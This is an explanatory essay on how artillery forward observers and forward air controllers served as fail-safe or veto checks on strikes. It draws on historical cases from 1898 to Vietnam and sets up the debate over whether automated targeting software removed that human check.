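# Human spotters and fail-safe checks in air and artillery targeting, and whether automated systems have removed them

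## How a strike is decided and what makes a check fail-safe

A human spotter watches a target for a gun crew or an aircrew that cannot see it, or cannot see it well enough to know what it is. In artillery, soldiers called forward observers ask for fire, correct it and can stop it. In air attacks, forward air controllers direct the aircraft from the ground or from another aircraft, and give or withhold permission to release weapons. The US and NATO now call a qualified controller on the ground a joint terminal attack controller. Both jobs took shape in the first half of the twentieth century, mainly to make fire accurate, but they also put someone in a position to report that shells were falling on friendly troops or that the supposed enemy position was a village.

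Much US targeting now runs through software that combines sensor data and intelligence records and manages the process from detecting a target to attacking it. Critics argue that this software has removed the spotter's check and that nothing equivalent has replaced it. Judging their argument requires some knowledge of how a strike is decided and what makes a check fail-safe.

### How gunners and pilots came to need an observer

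For about six centuries gunners used direct fire. They pointed the cannon at something they could see, watched where the ball landed and adjusted the next shot. *The Field Artillery System*, on the website British Artillery in World War 2, traces the move away from direct fire to a German sighting device of the early 1890s. Within about twenty years, gunners used direct fire only in exceptional circumstances.

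The new sights let a crew fire at a target it could not see, such as one behind a hill. The crew picked an aiming point visible from the gun, then used a graduated circle and a pointer to turn the barrel away from it by the correct angle. Printed tables gave the barrel's elevation and the amount of propellant for the range. The first shells seldom landed exactly right, so someone who could see them had to send back corrections. Spotters first did this by flag, and were using telephones by the time of the Russo-Japanese War in 1905, according to *Indirect Fire* (2020), a research paper from the Friends of the Canadian War Museum.

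Armies were slow to move the observer forward. At the battle of Spioenkop in the Boer War, officers still watched the target from the gun position, according to the South African Military History Society, and the British drill manual of 1896 told battery commanders to do the observing themselves when they could. Gunners on the Western Front went to war in 1914 expecting to wheel their guns into line with the infantry. The Australian War Memorial's *Finding the German guns* describes how crews pulled their guns back out of sight because guns in the open gave the enemy a clear shot, and how officers climbed trees, buildings and poles to see where the shells were landing and shouted the results down.

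Gunners also learned to fire without an observer. From about 1915 British heavy artillery practised "map shooting" against enemy guns, and armies later used the method for surprise. *British Artillery Fire Control*, from the same British website, explains that crews fired at map positions nobody could watch, because they lay deep behind the front or because it was dark, and used calculated corrections in place of an observer's. Soldiers call this unobserved fire, to distinguish it from observed fire, in which someone watches the target and the effect, and armies have used both for more than a century.

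A pilot over the front can often see the ground well enough, but cannot easily tell which soldiers are friendly or which treeline hides the enemy. In Nicaragua in the 1920s, US Marines took the heavy early radios out of most of their aircraft to carry more fuel and weapons. Troops on the ground instead used flares, cloth panels and written messages that the aircraft dropped or picked up. The US Marine Corps' *Supporting Arms Observer, Spotter, and Controller* (1998) traces the modern controller to the Pacific campaign of the Second World War. Marines with radios mounted on jeeps argued that, by talking to pilots directly, they could bring strikes within hundreds of yards of American troops instead of thousands. The method worked in the Philippines and on Okinawa.

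### The kill chain

US forces call the sequence from detecting a target to striking it and assessing the result a kill chain. The earliest use of the phrase that the writer Kevin Baker found for his essay *Kill Chain* (2026) dates from the 1990s, but US forces already divided the work into find, fix, fight and finish in the Second World War. The steps are now find, fix, track, target, engage and assess, and the US Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* describes what people do at each one.

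To find a target, staff direct drones, satellites, radar and other sensors at areas where they expect something to appear, and pick out the detections that might matter as candidates. To fix a candidate, they turn more sensors on it until they know its precise location and have positive identification, the required level of certainty that it is a lawful military target. They then track it continuously. If they lose it, they may have to fix it again, or find it again.

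The target step comes fourth and can take the longest. Staff decide what effect they want, match a weapon and an aircraft to it, and estimate the harm to civilians. They review the rules of engagement, the law of war and the no-strike list of off-limits places such as schools and hospitals. They also obtain approval to attack in this step. In the engage step, they confirm that the target is hostile and send the order to the crew or operator, who must receive and understand it. Afterwards they assess whether the strike had the intended effect and whether to attack again.

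These steps often overlap. The crew of an armed drone can find and fix a target almost at once, and may then go through the target and engage steps without a lengthy approval process. Staff can also save time by working on several steps in parallel.

The time available to decide a strike depends on whether the target is deliberate or dynamic. Staff prepare a deliberate target in advance and write it into a plan or into the air tasking order, the document that assigns aircraft to missions, normally for a 24-hour period. Each order usually takes 72 to 96 hours to prepare, so a headquarters typically has about five in progress at once, each at a different stage. A dynamic target is one that staff identify too late for that process, or a planned one whose status has changed, and they may have only minutes to deal with it. Either kind of target can be fixed or mobile. Staff can plan an attack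 on a mobile launcher days ahead, and a building can become a dynamic target when a particular person walks into it.

The US Air Force holds that the steps are essentially the same for deliberate and dynamic targets and differ only in timing. For a deliberate target, the overall commander approves the missions in the tasking order, and authority to attack then normally passes to the crews who fly them. For a dynamic target that nobody had specified before take-off, a crew may need final clearance during the flight from someone outside the headquarters, such as a controller in a radar aircraft or a forward air controller.

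Identification requirements can also differ between planned and improvised strikes. Italy's reservation to the targeting doctrine of NATO (2016) holds that dynamic targets are the only ones that forces must always positively identify during a mission, and that they do so in the fix step. On that view, a crew attacking a deliberate target may rely on an identification that someone else made earlier, from a file. Rules of engagement for a particular campaign can be stricter. But a planned strike doesn't automatically include a person who looks at the target on the day and approves the attack, whereas an improvised one often does. The Air Force acknowledges that improvised strikes leave less time for coordination, which increases the risk to civilians and friendly troops, and that commanders must decide how much of that risk to accept.

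### Fail-safe checks and veto checks

A fail-safe check stops the strike unless someone gives a positive confirmation. A veto check lets the strike go ahead unless someone, or some record, objects. Both allow the strike if whoever is responsible for the check answers yes and prevent it if the answer is no, so they differ only when there is no answer.

The US Strategic Air Command, which flew the country's nuclear bombers, gave the fail-safe check its best-known form. A surprise attack might destroy its bombers on the ground while leaders were still deciding how to respond, but sending them off at every radar alarm risked starting a war by mistake. The US Air Force's *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS* (1958) describes how commanders briefed each crew before launch to turn back at a set point on its route unless it received the "go" word. Bombers could then take off safely on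 a false alarm, unlike missiles, which nobody could turn back. On March 1, 1958 the chief of staff instructed the head of the command to launch the alert force automatically, under this rule, in a defence emergency.

In tests over the previous months, the go-ahead had reached 95% of the aircraft. The other 5% would have turned back even in a real war. When communications fail, every check of this kind stops even the attacks that commanders want. The Air Force accepted this and expected better equipment to bring the figure close to 100%.

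According to Time's *The Safety Catch On the Deterrent*, crews who did receive the order had to check it with their base, go through several cross-checks to rule out a decoy message, and obtain another confirmation before acting on it. Commanders could still recall them until the bombs fell. That recall was a veto check, because a crew that had passed the turning point with valid orders would have continued to the target unless it heard otherwise. The command also applied the fail-safe rule to bombers on airborne patrol. Between September and December 1958, it kept nuclear-armed B-52s continuously in the air from a base in Maine. The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, describes a system called Positive Control, under which such aircraft stayed on their circuits unless a go-code sent them towards Soviet territory.

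The go word confirmed that someone with authority had ordered the attack, but it gave the crew no information about what was at the target. A check can therefore be fail-safe against an unauthorized attack and still give no protection against a mistaken one, such as bombing a hospital believed to be a barracks.

Navies call the veto check command by veto, or command by negation. *Mission Command at Sea and Command by Veto*, an article written for the Australian Army's journal, traces the practice to the period from the Second World War to the 1950s, when radar, aircraft and guided weapons made sea combat too fast for a captain to make every decision. A trained officer now makes many of these decisions in the captain's presence and may assume approval unless the captain countermands the decision. The article treats this as a method for defence and routine procedure. A ship has seconds to respond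 to an incoming missile, but it is not usually under that time pressure when it attacks.

The same machine can have either kind of check. Operators of the Aegis combat system on Australia's Hobart-class destroyers can set it to fire at any threat that meets certain conditions unless a person watching intervenes, or to wait at certain points until a person acts. The captain of a ship that fires a Tomahawk cruise missile at a target on land has no say over the target. A higher headquarters develops and approves the mission, and the captain can object only if the launch endangers the ship or its immediate surroundings.

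A veto also depends on the objection reaching the people who are firing. In June 1898, during the Spanish-American War, the dispatch ship *Dolphin* shelled a Spanish position in Cuba without much direction and forced a platoon of US Marines from its position. The US Marine Corps recounts that the shelling stopped when Sergeant John H. Quick signalled to the ship by wigwag, a code of flag movements. If Quick had lacked a flag or a view of the ship, the guns would have kept firing at the Marines.

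Suppose a two-year-old intelligence report lists a building as an arms store, but a clinic has since moved in and nobody on the attacking side knows. Under a fail-safe check, the crew may not release its bombs until an observer in sight of the building confirms that it still holds arms. Fog covers the town, so no confirmation comes and the aircraft returns without bombing. Under a veto check, a staff officer looks for the building on the no-strike list and asks whether anyone objects. Nobody has added the clinic to the list and nobody objects, so the crew bombs the clinic. The attackers were equally ignorant in both cases, and nobody broke a rule. If the building had still been an arms store, the fail-safe check would have prevented a lawful strike that the veto check allowed.

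Even a fail-safe check does not protect against a wrong answer. On a clear day, an observer might mistake crates of medical supplies for ammunition and confirm the target, and the crew would bomb the clinic.

Strikes usually pass through both kinds of check. Approval in the target step is fail-safe on the question of authority, because an attack cannot go ahead without it. The no-strike list in the same step is a veto check, because it cannot stop an attack on a protected building that is missing from it. An officer's approval can therefore be genuine but still rely on the absence of an objection to protect civilians.

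### The four premises

The argument that automation has removed the human fail-safe became prominent after US forces struck a school in Minab, Iran, on February 28, 2026. Its main object is the Maven Smart System, the targeting and command software that the company Palantir built for the US military. It has four premises:

1. Strikes used to need the word of someone who could see the target.
2. Such people did stop attacks on civilians.
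3. Automated systems have taken that step out.
4. Nothing now in place does the same work.

Each claim needs its own evidence. If many strikes never depended on an observer's word, software cannot have removed that dependence. If observers mainly protected their own side's troops, as Sergeant Quick did, civilians have lost less by their absence than claimed. The phrase "nothing now in place" also covers commanders' approval, intelligence reviews, lists of protected sites and the legal duty to cancel an attack on a target that turns out to be civilian. Those safeguards might be inadequate even if the older ones were never as good as people remember.

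In *Kill Chain*, Baker agrees with the core of the claim, arguing that Maven eliminated the discretion people once used to catch mistakes, but he traces the underlying failure to air wars fought long before AI. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, comes close to denying the claim. In a statement quoted in *Iran war shows how AI speeds up military ‘kill chains’* (Jones and Kinsella, 2026), he says the AI tools sift data so that leaders can make better decisions, and make them faster than the enemy can react.

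## The artillery observer and the order to stop firing

Observed artillery fire fits the first premise better than most kinds of attack. Gun crews wait for an observer watching the target to ask for a shell, and after it lands they wait for the observer to ask for the next. The observer can therefore end an attack by keeping quiet. But armies designed this procedure to hit the enemy without hitting their own infantry, and it has exceptions that let crews fire at targets nobody can see. How far it protected civilians depended on the details of the procedure and its exceptions.

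### The observer, the fire direction centre and the guns

Indirect fire splits the work that one gun crew used to do alone among three groups in different places. The US Army's *FM 6-30*, an observer manual that the Army has since replaced, describes how they divide it. The forward observer moves with the infantry, finds targets and asks for fire. The fire direction centre, a small staff in the battery's headquarters, turns the request into settings for the barrel, the propellant and the fuze. The gun crews apply the settings and fire.

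Under this system, each infantry platoon has a two-man observer party, and an artillery lieutenant with the company listens to every request the parties send. Depending on the parties' training, the lieutenant may let them call on any available guns, assign them to one unit, or make them send every request through the company team.

The team took decades to work well. In the First World War, according to the US Marine Corps, gunners lacked portable, reliable communications and could not redirect their fire quickly when the situation changed. Tactical radios eventually solved the problem. The Marines built a similar team for ships' guns in the Second World War. A section formed in late 1943 turned the Hawaiian island of Kahoolawe into a gunnery school and later supervised qualification firing for 532 warships. It first put trained Marine officers into spotting aircraft, then switched to training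 teams to spot from the ground.

This division of labour makes the crews depend on the observer. They know the angle of the barrel but cannot tell whether the shell will land on a barracks or a school. The fire direction centre has a map position and whatever the observer has told it. The observer's view also has gaps, even where it now comes from a drone. Marine observers in a defensive position draw a diagram of the ground where a target could stay out of sight.

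### The request for fire

Observers send their request, the call for fire, in a fixed order. It has six elements:

1. Observer identification: who is calling.
2. Warning order: the type of mission. "Adjust fire" means that the observer expects to correct the aim first. "Fire for effect" means that the observer trusts the location enough for all the guns to fire at once.
3. Target location: a map reference, a direction and distance from the observer, or a shift from a point that both sides already know.
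4. Target description: what the target is, what it is doing, how many people or vehicles it contains and how much protection they have.
5. Method of engagement: the ammunition the observer wants, and a warning if friendly troops are close.
6. Method of fire and control: how the guns should fire, who decides the moment, and whether the observer can see the target.

The observer sends these in three transmissions, and the fire direction centre reads each one back. An observer who hears a mistake says "correction" and sends the right version. On a radio the enemy could listen to, the centre also challenges the caller with code letters, and treats a reply as suspect if it takes longer than 20 seconds. As with the bombers' go word, a correct reply helps to establish who is calling but doesn't verify what is at the target.

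The US Army calls the observer's message "a request for fire, not an order". The officer in charge of the centre decides whether and how to attack, then tells the observer which unit will fire, any changes to the request, how many rounds each gun will fire and the target number. The US Marine Corps gunnery manual *FM 6-40/MCWP 3-1.6.19* advises this officer to honour the request when possible, because the observer is watching the target and talks directly to the infantry commander. The officer can refuse, but seldom has independent grounds to doubt the observer's description.

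Observers can also describe a target they have not seen. The US Marine Corps' *Call for Indirect Fire*, a handout for new officers, opens with an account from Vietnam in which a reconnaissance team finds an enemy base camp. The team asks for a shell on "voices in stream bed", corrects the aim by 100 metres and calls for fire for effect before the first North Vietnamese soldiers come out of the trees. The team was right about the voices, but its request would have been the same if the voices had belonged to villagers.

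### Bracketing and the pauses between shells

An observer with a map, compass and binoculars misplaces a target by about 500 metres on average, which the US Army considered no better than observers had managed in the Second World War. The first shell therefore usually misses. In an adjust-fire mission, one gun normally fires one shell at a time, and the observer tells the centre how far to move the next one.

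Sideways errors are fairly easy to correct. The observer measures the angle between the burst and the target in mils, each 1/6,400 of a circle. One mil spans about one metre at a distance of one kilometre, so the observer multiplies the angle by the distance in kilometres to get the error in metres. If a shell bursts 35 mils to the right of a target four kilometres away, the correction is 35 × 4, or 140 metres to the left.

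Distance is harder to judge. Observers can often see that a shell has burst beyond the target or short of it, but not by exactly how much. They can find the range by bracketing, which means getting one burst on each side of the target and then repeatedly halving the gap. In the Army's example, the first shell lands beyond the target, and the observer sends "drop 400" to bring the next one 400 metres closer. It lands short, so the target is between the two bursts. The observer sends "add 200", and the third shell lands beyond the target. The observer sends "drop 100", and the fourth lands short. The observer then sends "add 50, fire for effect", and all the guns chosen for the mission fire.

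Suppose the first shell landed 270 metres beyond the target. The next three would land 130 metres short, 70 metres beyond and 30 metres short, and the last correction would centre the fire 20 metres beyond the target. The observer doesn't know the first shell was 270 metres too far, but the bursts can fall beyond, short, beyond and short only if it was between 200 and 300 metres too far. The four corrections together move the fire back 250 metres, so its centre must be within 50 metres of the target. Individual shells still scatter around that centre.

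Gunners devised bracketing for accuracy, but it also gives the observer four chances to stop. To judge each burst, the observer has to look at the ground around the target, and might see a family run out of a house that had seemed empty. If the observer sends no correction, whether by choice or because the radio has broken or the observer has died, the crew has no new aim to fire on. In the previous section's terms, this is a fail-safe check, repeated before every adjusting shell and again before fire for effect. An obvious weakness is that the first shell has to land before anyone can correct the aim, and with a 500-metre error it might hit a village the observer never meant to shell.

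Gunners have good reasons to want fewer of these pauses, because surprise fire causes the most casualties and each adjusting shell gives the enemy more time to take cover or leave. Any civilians nearby get the same warning. The US Army therefore teaches faster methods alongside full bracketing. In hasty bracketing, the observer uses the first bracket to judge the size of the final correction by eye. In one-round adjustment, the observer corrects the first shell and goes straight to fire for effect. The ideal is to fire for effect from the start, with no adjustment.

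Laser rangefinders and electronic position-finding made that ideal achievable for trained observers. Much of the repeated looking was therefore already disappearing, for reasons unrelated to automated target selection. The observer still had to ask for fire, but might need to ask only once. Computers also took over much of the arithmetic at the centre. *Delivery of Fires*, part of an Army manual, treats this change as a new way of doing the same job.

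After fire for effect, the observer looks at the result and can then correct the aim, ask for the same fire again, or end the mission with a report on the damage.

### Holding fire and stopping it

Observers who want to choose exactly when the guns fire add "at my command" to the request. The crews load and aim, the centre reports that they are ready, and the crews fire when the observer says "fire". Doctrine recommends this for surprise, because all the guns can then fire together. It would also let an observer wait for a farm cart to leave the road.

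This control covers only part of the mission. The US Marine Corps teaches that the observer's "fire" applies to the adjusting rounds and to the first volley of fire for effect. If a battery of six guns is firing four rounds from each, the observer releases only the first six shells. The fail-safe check then becomes a veto check, because the other 18 shells follow unless someone intervenes.

Two commands serve as that veto. After "cease loading", the crews load no more shells but may fire any already in the guns. "Check firing" stops all firing immediately. The US Army and US Marine Corps' *FM 6-50, MCWP 3-1.6.23* (1996) lets anyone give this command, whatever their rank or job, but only in an emergency or after noticing a safety violation. They can shout it, send it to the guns' digital displays, or signal it by raising a hand in front of the forehead, palm forward, and swinging it up and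 down. The battery must then find and correct the problem.

A loader who notices the wrong fuze can use this command to stop a battery. But a loader behind a hill cannot see a crowded street several kilometres away, so in practice only the observer, or someone else with a view of the target, can use it to protect civilians. They also need a working radio, because the observer cannot stop the attack if the link fails during fire for effect. If the link fails before the observer requests fire, the attack does not happen.

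With ships' guns, the person who gave the order to stop firing must also be the one to cancel it, according to *Check Firing and Cancel Check Firing*, part of a simulator manual for naval gunfire. The ship therefore keeps firing unless someone objects, but once someone does, it cannot resume until that person agrees.

No command can call back a shell in flight. In a US Marine Corps example, the centre tells the observer that the flight time is 34 seconds. The centre reports "shot" when the gun fires and can send "splash" five seconds before the burst. If children walk into the target area between the two messages, the observer can stop the next shell but not the one already in the air. During fire for effect, an entire volley may already be on its way.

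Observers can also request fire on a target they can't see. They add "cannot observe" to the request when trees, weather, smoke or the shape of the ground hides the target, as long as they have reason to believe it is there and think it important enough to fire on without adjustment. The crews still wait for the observer's word, but the observer is now inferring that the target is there. Marine gunnery doctrine also counts weapons-locating radars among the sources that can do an observer's job. A radar can locate an enemy gun without showing whether people live next to it. For some planned targets, the crews have the aim worked out in advance and fire on a prearranged signal instead of the usual sequence of commands. The person who gives the signal may or may not be watching the target.

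### Second checks and lines on the map

Several people check the observer's request before a crew fires. In a fire direction centre without computers, one soldier plots the target on the main chart and measures its range and direction. Another checks those measurements on a second chart and marks the target on a map of the current situation. The officer in charge checks the target's location against the positions of friendly troops and any restrictions on the map. If the battery is choosing its own missions, a battalion centre listens in and can change the battery's plan or take control.

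At the guns, one crew reads back the spoken commands so that the centre can hear any error. Each section chief checks the settings and the sight before firing. The US Army and US Marine Corps add another safeguard because a crew may be free to fire once it has the barrel's elevation, which comes near the end of the commands. If the centre finds an error before announcing the elevation, it sends a correction. If it finds one later, it must order "check firing" before sending the correction.

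Checks like these can prevent a shell from landing in the wrong place, but they are much less useful when the observer has misidentified the people at the requested location. The US Marine Corps lists nine matters for the officer at the centre to consider, from the supply of ammunition to the enemy's ability to locate the guns. Civilians are not among the nine headings, although map restrictions and the commander's guidance can cover them. Some formal safety rules also apply mainly to training. The range-safety regulation of the US Army and US Marine Corps, for example, is only advisory for deployed units in combat.

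Map restrictions can protect a place even when the observer and the officer know nothing about it. The US Army's *Fire Support* (2011) defines a no-fire area as one that neither fire nor its effects may enter. A shell that lands outside but throws fragments across the boundary therefore breaks the rule too. A unit of any size may draw such an area. There are two exceptions:

- The headquarters that drew the area may approve a particular mission inside it.
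- If an enemy inside the area attacks friendly troops, their commander may fire back when they need immediate protection, using the minimum force needed to defend them.

A restrictive fire area is less strict. Crews may fire into it within stated limits, but must coordinate with the headquarters that established the area before exceeding those limits. In a free-fire area, crews may fire any weapon without further coordination with that headquarters. An observer still has to pick a lawful target there, although the name can suggest that everyone inside is one. The definition removes only the need to coordinate.

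A no-fire area contains both kinds of check. A battery needs positive approval to shell a hospital inside the boundary, so if headquarters doesn't reply, the battery may not fire except in self-defence. But for a hospital that nobody has marked, the map is only a veto check, with the same gap as the no-strike list.

### Protection for friendly troops and for civilians

Friendly troops get more specific protection than civilians in these procedures. An observer calling for artillery or mortars must announce "danger close" when shells will land within 600 metres of friendly troops. The distance rises to 750 metres for smaller naval guns and 1,000 metres for larger ones. The observer then moves the bursts towards the enemy in steps of 100 metres or less, instead of bracketing the target with large jumps across it. The US Marine Corps tells its trainees that beyond 600 metres there is a 99% assurance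 that friendly troops will not take casualties. Commanders may still approve closer fire.

None of the six elements of a call for fire requires the observer to report how far away the nearest civilians are, and no set distance triggers smaller corrections to protect them. Commanders also draw restrictive fire lines with friendly forces in mind, to stop two that are moving towards each other from shelling each other or wasting fire on the same target. No-fire and restrictive fire areas have a wider purpose. The US Army says restrictive measures in general safeguard friendly forces as well as noncombatants, facilities and terrain.

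Observers have a duty towards civilians. The US Army requires members of the fire support team, including observers, to make sure that a target is legal and that their tactics are lawful. It gives the example of a battalion of 155-millimetre howitzers attacking a single sniper or armoured vehicle in a heavily populated town with shells that scatter small bomblets. The Army calls this a waste of firepower that may also break the rule of proportionality, under which the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive in relation to the military advantage.

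This puts the duty on the people best placed to carry it out, since they can see the town. But nothing in the call for fire requires the centre to ask whether civilians are present, or the observer to confirm that they are absent, before the guns fire. The observer's request is a fail-safe check that someone wants fire at that location. It is a fail-safe check for civilians only if the observer looks for them and is willing to hold back.

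### Observers who held their fire

There are few public accounts of artillery observers stopping fire because of civilians. The manuals explain how an observer could do this but include no examples. Sergeant Quick's signal in 1898 saved Marines rather than civilians.

This doesn't show that such decisions were rare. Observers who notice civilians and decide against asking for fire have no mission to report. In the US Army and US Marine Corps, each gun section records fire commands and ammunition on a form, which has no entry for a request that nobody made. If an observer ends a mission early, the form may show only that the crew fired fewer shells. Refusals that caused a dispute are more likely to have been documented than those that everyone accepted.

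Artillery crews also fired many shells without an observer who could have told them to stop. In a dissertation based on artillery records from Vietnam, Hawkins (2013) found that before 1968 the US Army used nearly 40% of its artillery ammunition there on harassment and interdiction fire, a form of unobserved fire.

A clearer account of someone refusing to attack after seeing civilians comes from the air war in Vietnam. The Eisenhower Media Network, a group of former military and national security officials who criticise US military policy, tells the story of Cotton Hildreth, an Air Force pilot. Hildreth and his wingman were ordered to destroy a village with napalm. They first flew low and slow over it in A-1 Skyraiders, which are propeller-driven attack aircraft. Children waved at them, and both pilots refused to drop the napalm.

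Hildreth took his concerns to General William Momyer, the commander of the Seventh Air Force, who assured him that he was "doing some good, somewhere". The story depends on Hildreth's own recollection, which he shared 15 years after he retired. Nothing in it suggests that anyone who could see the village had checked the order before the pilots arrived. The pilots' refusal stopped their own attack, but the village was destroyed within days.

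## The forward air controller and permission to drop

In air attacks near troops, the forward air controller often has the final say over whether a pilot may release a weapon. South Vietnam had a strict version of this rule, with several exceptions. The US Air Force investigated many of the strikes that went wrong under it.

### From a tank in Tunisia to the air over Korea

Rowley (1976), in *Tactics and Techniques of Close Air Support Operations 1961-1973*, a US Air Force history, traces the Allies' use of forward air controllers to North Africa. In March 1943 the British put a controller in a tank on high ground near El Hamma in Tunisia, where he directed more than 400 air strikes on German positions. Later that year the US Fifth Army used controllers nicknamed Rover Joes in Italy.

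A controller on a hill can see only the ground in front of the hill. By the end of the war in Europe, some American controllers were working from light aircraft, but the Army's postwar manual treated this as exceptional. It became normal during the Korean War. According to Rowley's earlier history, *USAF FAC Operations in Southeast Asia 1961-1965* (1972), the first two control parties sent to Korea in 1950 had old radio jeeps that soon broke down on the rough roads, and mountains hid the enemy from them. The jets flew from Japan, about 350 miles away, and had fuel for only 15 to 20 minutes over the battlefield.

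On July 9, 1950, two lieutenants borrowed an Army light aircraft and controlled 20 flights of attack aircraft from it. The Air Force then formed a squadron of airborne controllers, known by their call sign, Mosquito. During the first 18 months of the Korean War, airborne controllers directed 93% of close air support strikes, which are attacks on enemies near friendly troops. The Air Force disbanded the squadron after the war, when it turned its attention to nuclear bombers.

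### South Vietnam's rules and their exceptions

In *Mosquitoes to Wolves*, Lester (1997) explains that controllers became mandatory for air strikes in South Vietnam because the war had no clearly defined enemy or conventional front line. Earlier, when the first US Air Force crews arrived, a South Vietnamese pilot could attack any target that the air operations centre or a higher authority had approved. This approval was a fail-safe check on authority, but it didn't require anyone to look at the target.

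American officers helped draft new rules, which South Vietnam's general staff approved in April 1962. That November, the US command issued restrictions for its own aircraft. The South Vietnamese had to approve every target, and a controller from their air force had to identify and mark it. American strike aircraft also had to carry a South Vietnamese crew member.

These rules were partly diplomatic. The Americans were officially in the country to advise and train, and Washington worried about being accused of violating the Geneva Accords of 1954. This helps explain why an American who could see the target was not allowed to take the controller's place.

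The check could stop a strike even when people on the ground were asking for it. In 1962 General Curtis LeMay, the Air Force's chief of staff, reported an incident in which the South Vietnamese controller failed to arrive. The American instructors flying with the strike pilots could see a firefight below and an officer in a jeep pointing towards the enemy, but they refused to authorize the attack and had the bombs dropped in the ocean.

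In April 1964 the Viet Cong trapped a Ranger force on a training patrol, reportedly leaving six men dead or wounded. Air Force T-28s reached the scene but could not attack without a South Vietnamese controller, although a US Army observation aircraft was overhead. Armed Army helicopters, which operated under looser rules, came to the Rangers' aid. In January 1965 Colonel Allison Brooks, an Air Force officer, argued that any trained person on the ground or in the air should be allowed to identify and mark a target.

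Rowley also describes several exceptions:

- Special Forces teams could use a chosen representative of the South Vietnamese government, who could approve targets, in place of a controller.
- From January 1963 American pilots could defend an outpost at night without a South Vietnamese controller if an aircraft dropping flares directed them and stayed in contact with the ground and the strike crew.
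- They could also attack without one in free-fire zones.
- From July 1964, if no controller was available, the ground commander could direct the aircraft by any means available.

Approval of the target remained separate from permission to drop. Lester describes controllers as the eyes of the province chiefs, who could authorize strikes in their areas. Many controllers moved to provincial headquarters to be close to the chiefs and their intelligence. *Short Rounds* (Adamcik, 1972), an Air Force study of strikes that hit the wrong people, reports that by 1971 every target in South Vietnam needed the province chief's approval.

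That approval depended on accurate information about who was where. On April 27, 1971, a gunship crew on a training flight had clearance from the province chief to fire into an area called "Bravo Box". The crew noticed movement and flares, and asked again. South Korean officers replied that no friendly troops were in Bravo Box, and the crew opened fire, wounding two South Korean soldiers. The Koreans and the American air unit had used the name for different areas.

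On the Laotian stretch of the Mekong, crews were not allowed to hunt for targets and could attack only those validated by the American air attaché in Vientiane, a Laotian guide on the ground, or a Laotian officer flying with an American controller. A few miles downstream in Cambodia, crews could attack motorboats by day and any boat by night.

On July 4, 1971, a gunship crew acting as its own controller found ten motorboats in Laos, about five nautical miles from the Cambodian border. The crew sent the boats' correct coordinates to an airborne command post, which passed them to headquarters along with a reading that placed the gunship in Cambodia. Headquarters noticed the discrepancy and approved the attack only if the target was in Cambodia. The command post relayed the approval without the condition. The gunship fired on the boats, which were civilian, and killed eight or nine people. Visibility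 was unlimited, but nobody who could have recognized the boats as friendly had checked them.

Critics thought the restrictions went too far. In *Vietnam Rules of Engagement Declassified*, Goldwater (1985) told the US Senate that civilian officials had denied the armed forces a victory by imposing these restrictions.

### How a controller directed a strike

In the early 1960s most controllers flew the O-1 Bird Dog, a light propeller aircraft. The controller met the strike aircraft some distance from the target to avoid warning the enemy, then flew ahead at 150 to 800 feet to look for the target. After finding it, the controller radioed the ground command post to reconfirm the strike, told the pilots it was approved, and marked the target.

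Early controllers often marked a target by dropping a smoke grenade out of the window. This was inaccurate unless they flew below 50 feet, so they increasingly used rockets that burst into white smoke. A controller with no markers left could tell the strike pilot to watch the shadow of the controller's plane, a Bird Dog, and then call out when the shadow passed over the target. All these methods could mislead the pilot. Smoke got trapped under trees, and the shadow method worked only if the strike aircraft was almost directly above the Bird Dog.

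Project CHECO's *Short Rounds January 1972* (1977), from the Air Force programme that documented the war, describes a strike near An Loc on May 13, 1972 that shows the remaining steps. A controller sent three jets against a suspected mortar position. He briefed the pilots on the target, told them to attack from north to south and marked the spot. The ground commander confirmed that the mark was in the right place, and the pilots reported seeing both the mark and the target.

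The first pilot lost sight of the target in cloud and flew over without releasing his bombs, which pilots call a dry pass. The second still had it in sight and received clearance, but his bombs landed about 950 metres away, within 50 metres of friendly troops. The controller immediately told the third pilot to hold, but the pilot had already released his bombs without clearance. They landed in the target area.

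The direction of attack was another safeguard. Bombs tend to land short of the aiming point or beyond it more than to one side, so controllers often had pilots fly parallel to the line of friendly troops. This only worked if someone had told the controller where all the troops were.

### Strikes that controllers spoiled or cancelled

Rowley gives direct evidence that some controllers protected civilians. South Vietnamese controllers often hesitated to direct a strike if they doubted the target was valid or thought civilians were nearby. On August 3, 1964, the crew of a US Army observation aircraft in Ba Xuyen province reported camouflaged structures and called for air strikes. The controller feared civilians were inside and placed the first strike 500 metres to the south. Two monks later walked out of a pagoda in the target area, and the remaining strikes did not go ahead.

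On September 24 that year, another controller sent a strike into empty fields. Afterwards, in tears, he reported that he had seen women and children in the target area.

At first, neither controller openly refused. Both let the pilots drop bombs where the controllers expected no harm, so a tally of missions would have counted these as strikes carried out. There appears to be no published total of strikes that controllers refused or aborted in Vietnam, and even an accurate one would leave out the bombs dropped in the fields.

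The Viet Cong evidently noticed the hesitation. Rowley reports that they learned to dress as women and carry children when aircraft came over. These accounts come from Air Force records and may exaggerate how common the trick was, but it would have been pointless if controllers and pilots had always attacked anyway. The trick also gave controllers a reason to distrust what looked like a group of civilians.

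### Short rounds

The Air Force borrowed the term "short round" from artillery, where it meant a shell that fell short. In 1971 it used the term for any air attack that killed or injured friendly troops or noncombatants. In September 1972 it widened the definition to include accidental hits on friendly installations, even when nobody was hurt. The change followed an attack in Laos that had gone unreported until the local press accused the CIA of trying to assassinate a provincial governor.

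Adamcik describes 12 short rounds in 1971 that killed at least 62 people in total. In nine of them, which killed 47 people, someone outside the attacking crew was acting as controller, so a controller's presence did not guarantee safety.

In several mistaken strikes, the people involved had different targets in mind. On April 3, 1971, in poor visibility over northern Laos, a pilot did not see the controller's latest mark and asked whether the target was the hill with a large bald spot. The controller said yes and cleared him to attack. The pilot was looking at a similar hill two kilometres away, and his bombs killed 16 friendly troops. On October 18, an American adviser on the ground tried to move a target's map reference by one kilometre, from 033850 to 033860. The controller replied that he had heard him clearly, but later testified that he had heard the old number each time. The strike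 killed 18 South Vietnamese soldiers. The Air Force then required the controller and the person requesting the strike to confirm the coordinates twice, and the controller to confirm them again with the brigade's operations centre.

In other cases it was unclear whether the pilot had permission. On March 14 a controller lost sight of a strike aircraft in cloud. Its pilot heard a correction based on the previous aircraft's bombs, took it as clearance and attacked. Ground fire hit the aircraft just before release, which the investigator considered the most probable cause of the miss. The bombs killed nine South Vietnamese soldiers. Earlier that month another controller had cleared two aircraft to lay a smoke screen although he could not see them, and the burning smoke injured 38 soldiers. The Air Force then ordered controllers to see each strike aircraft before clearing it.

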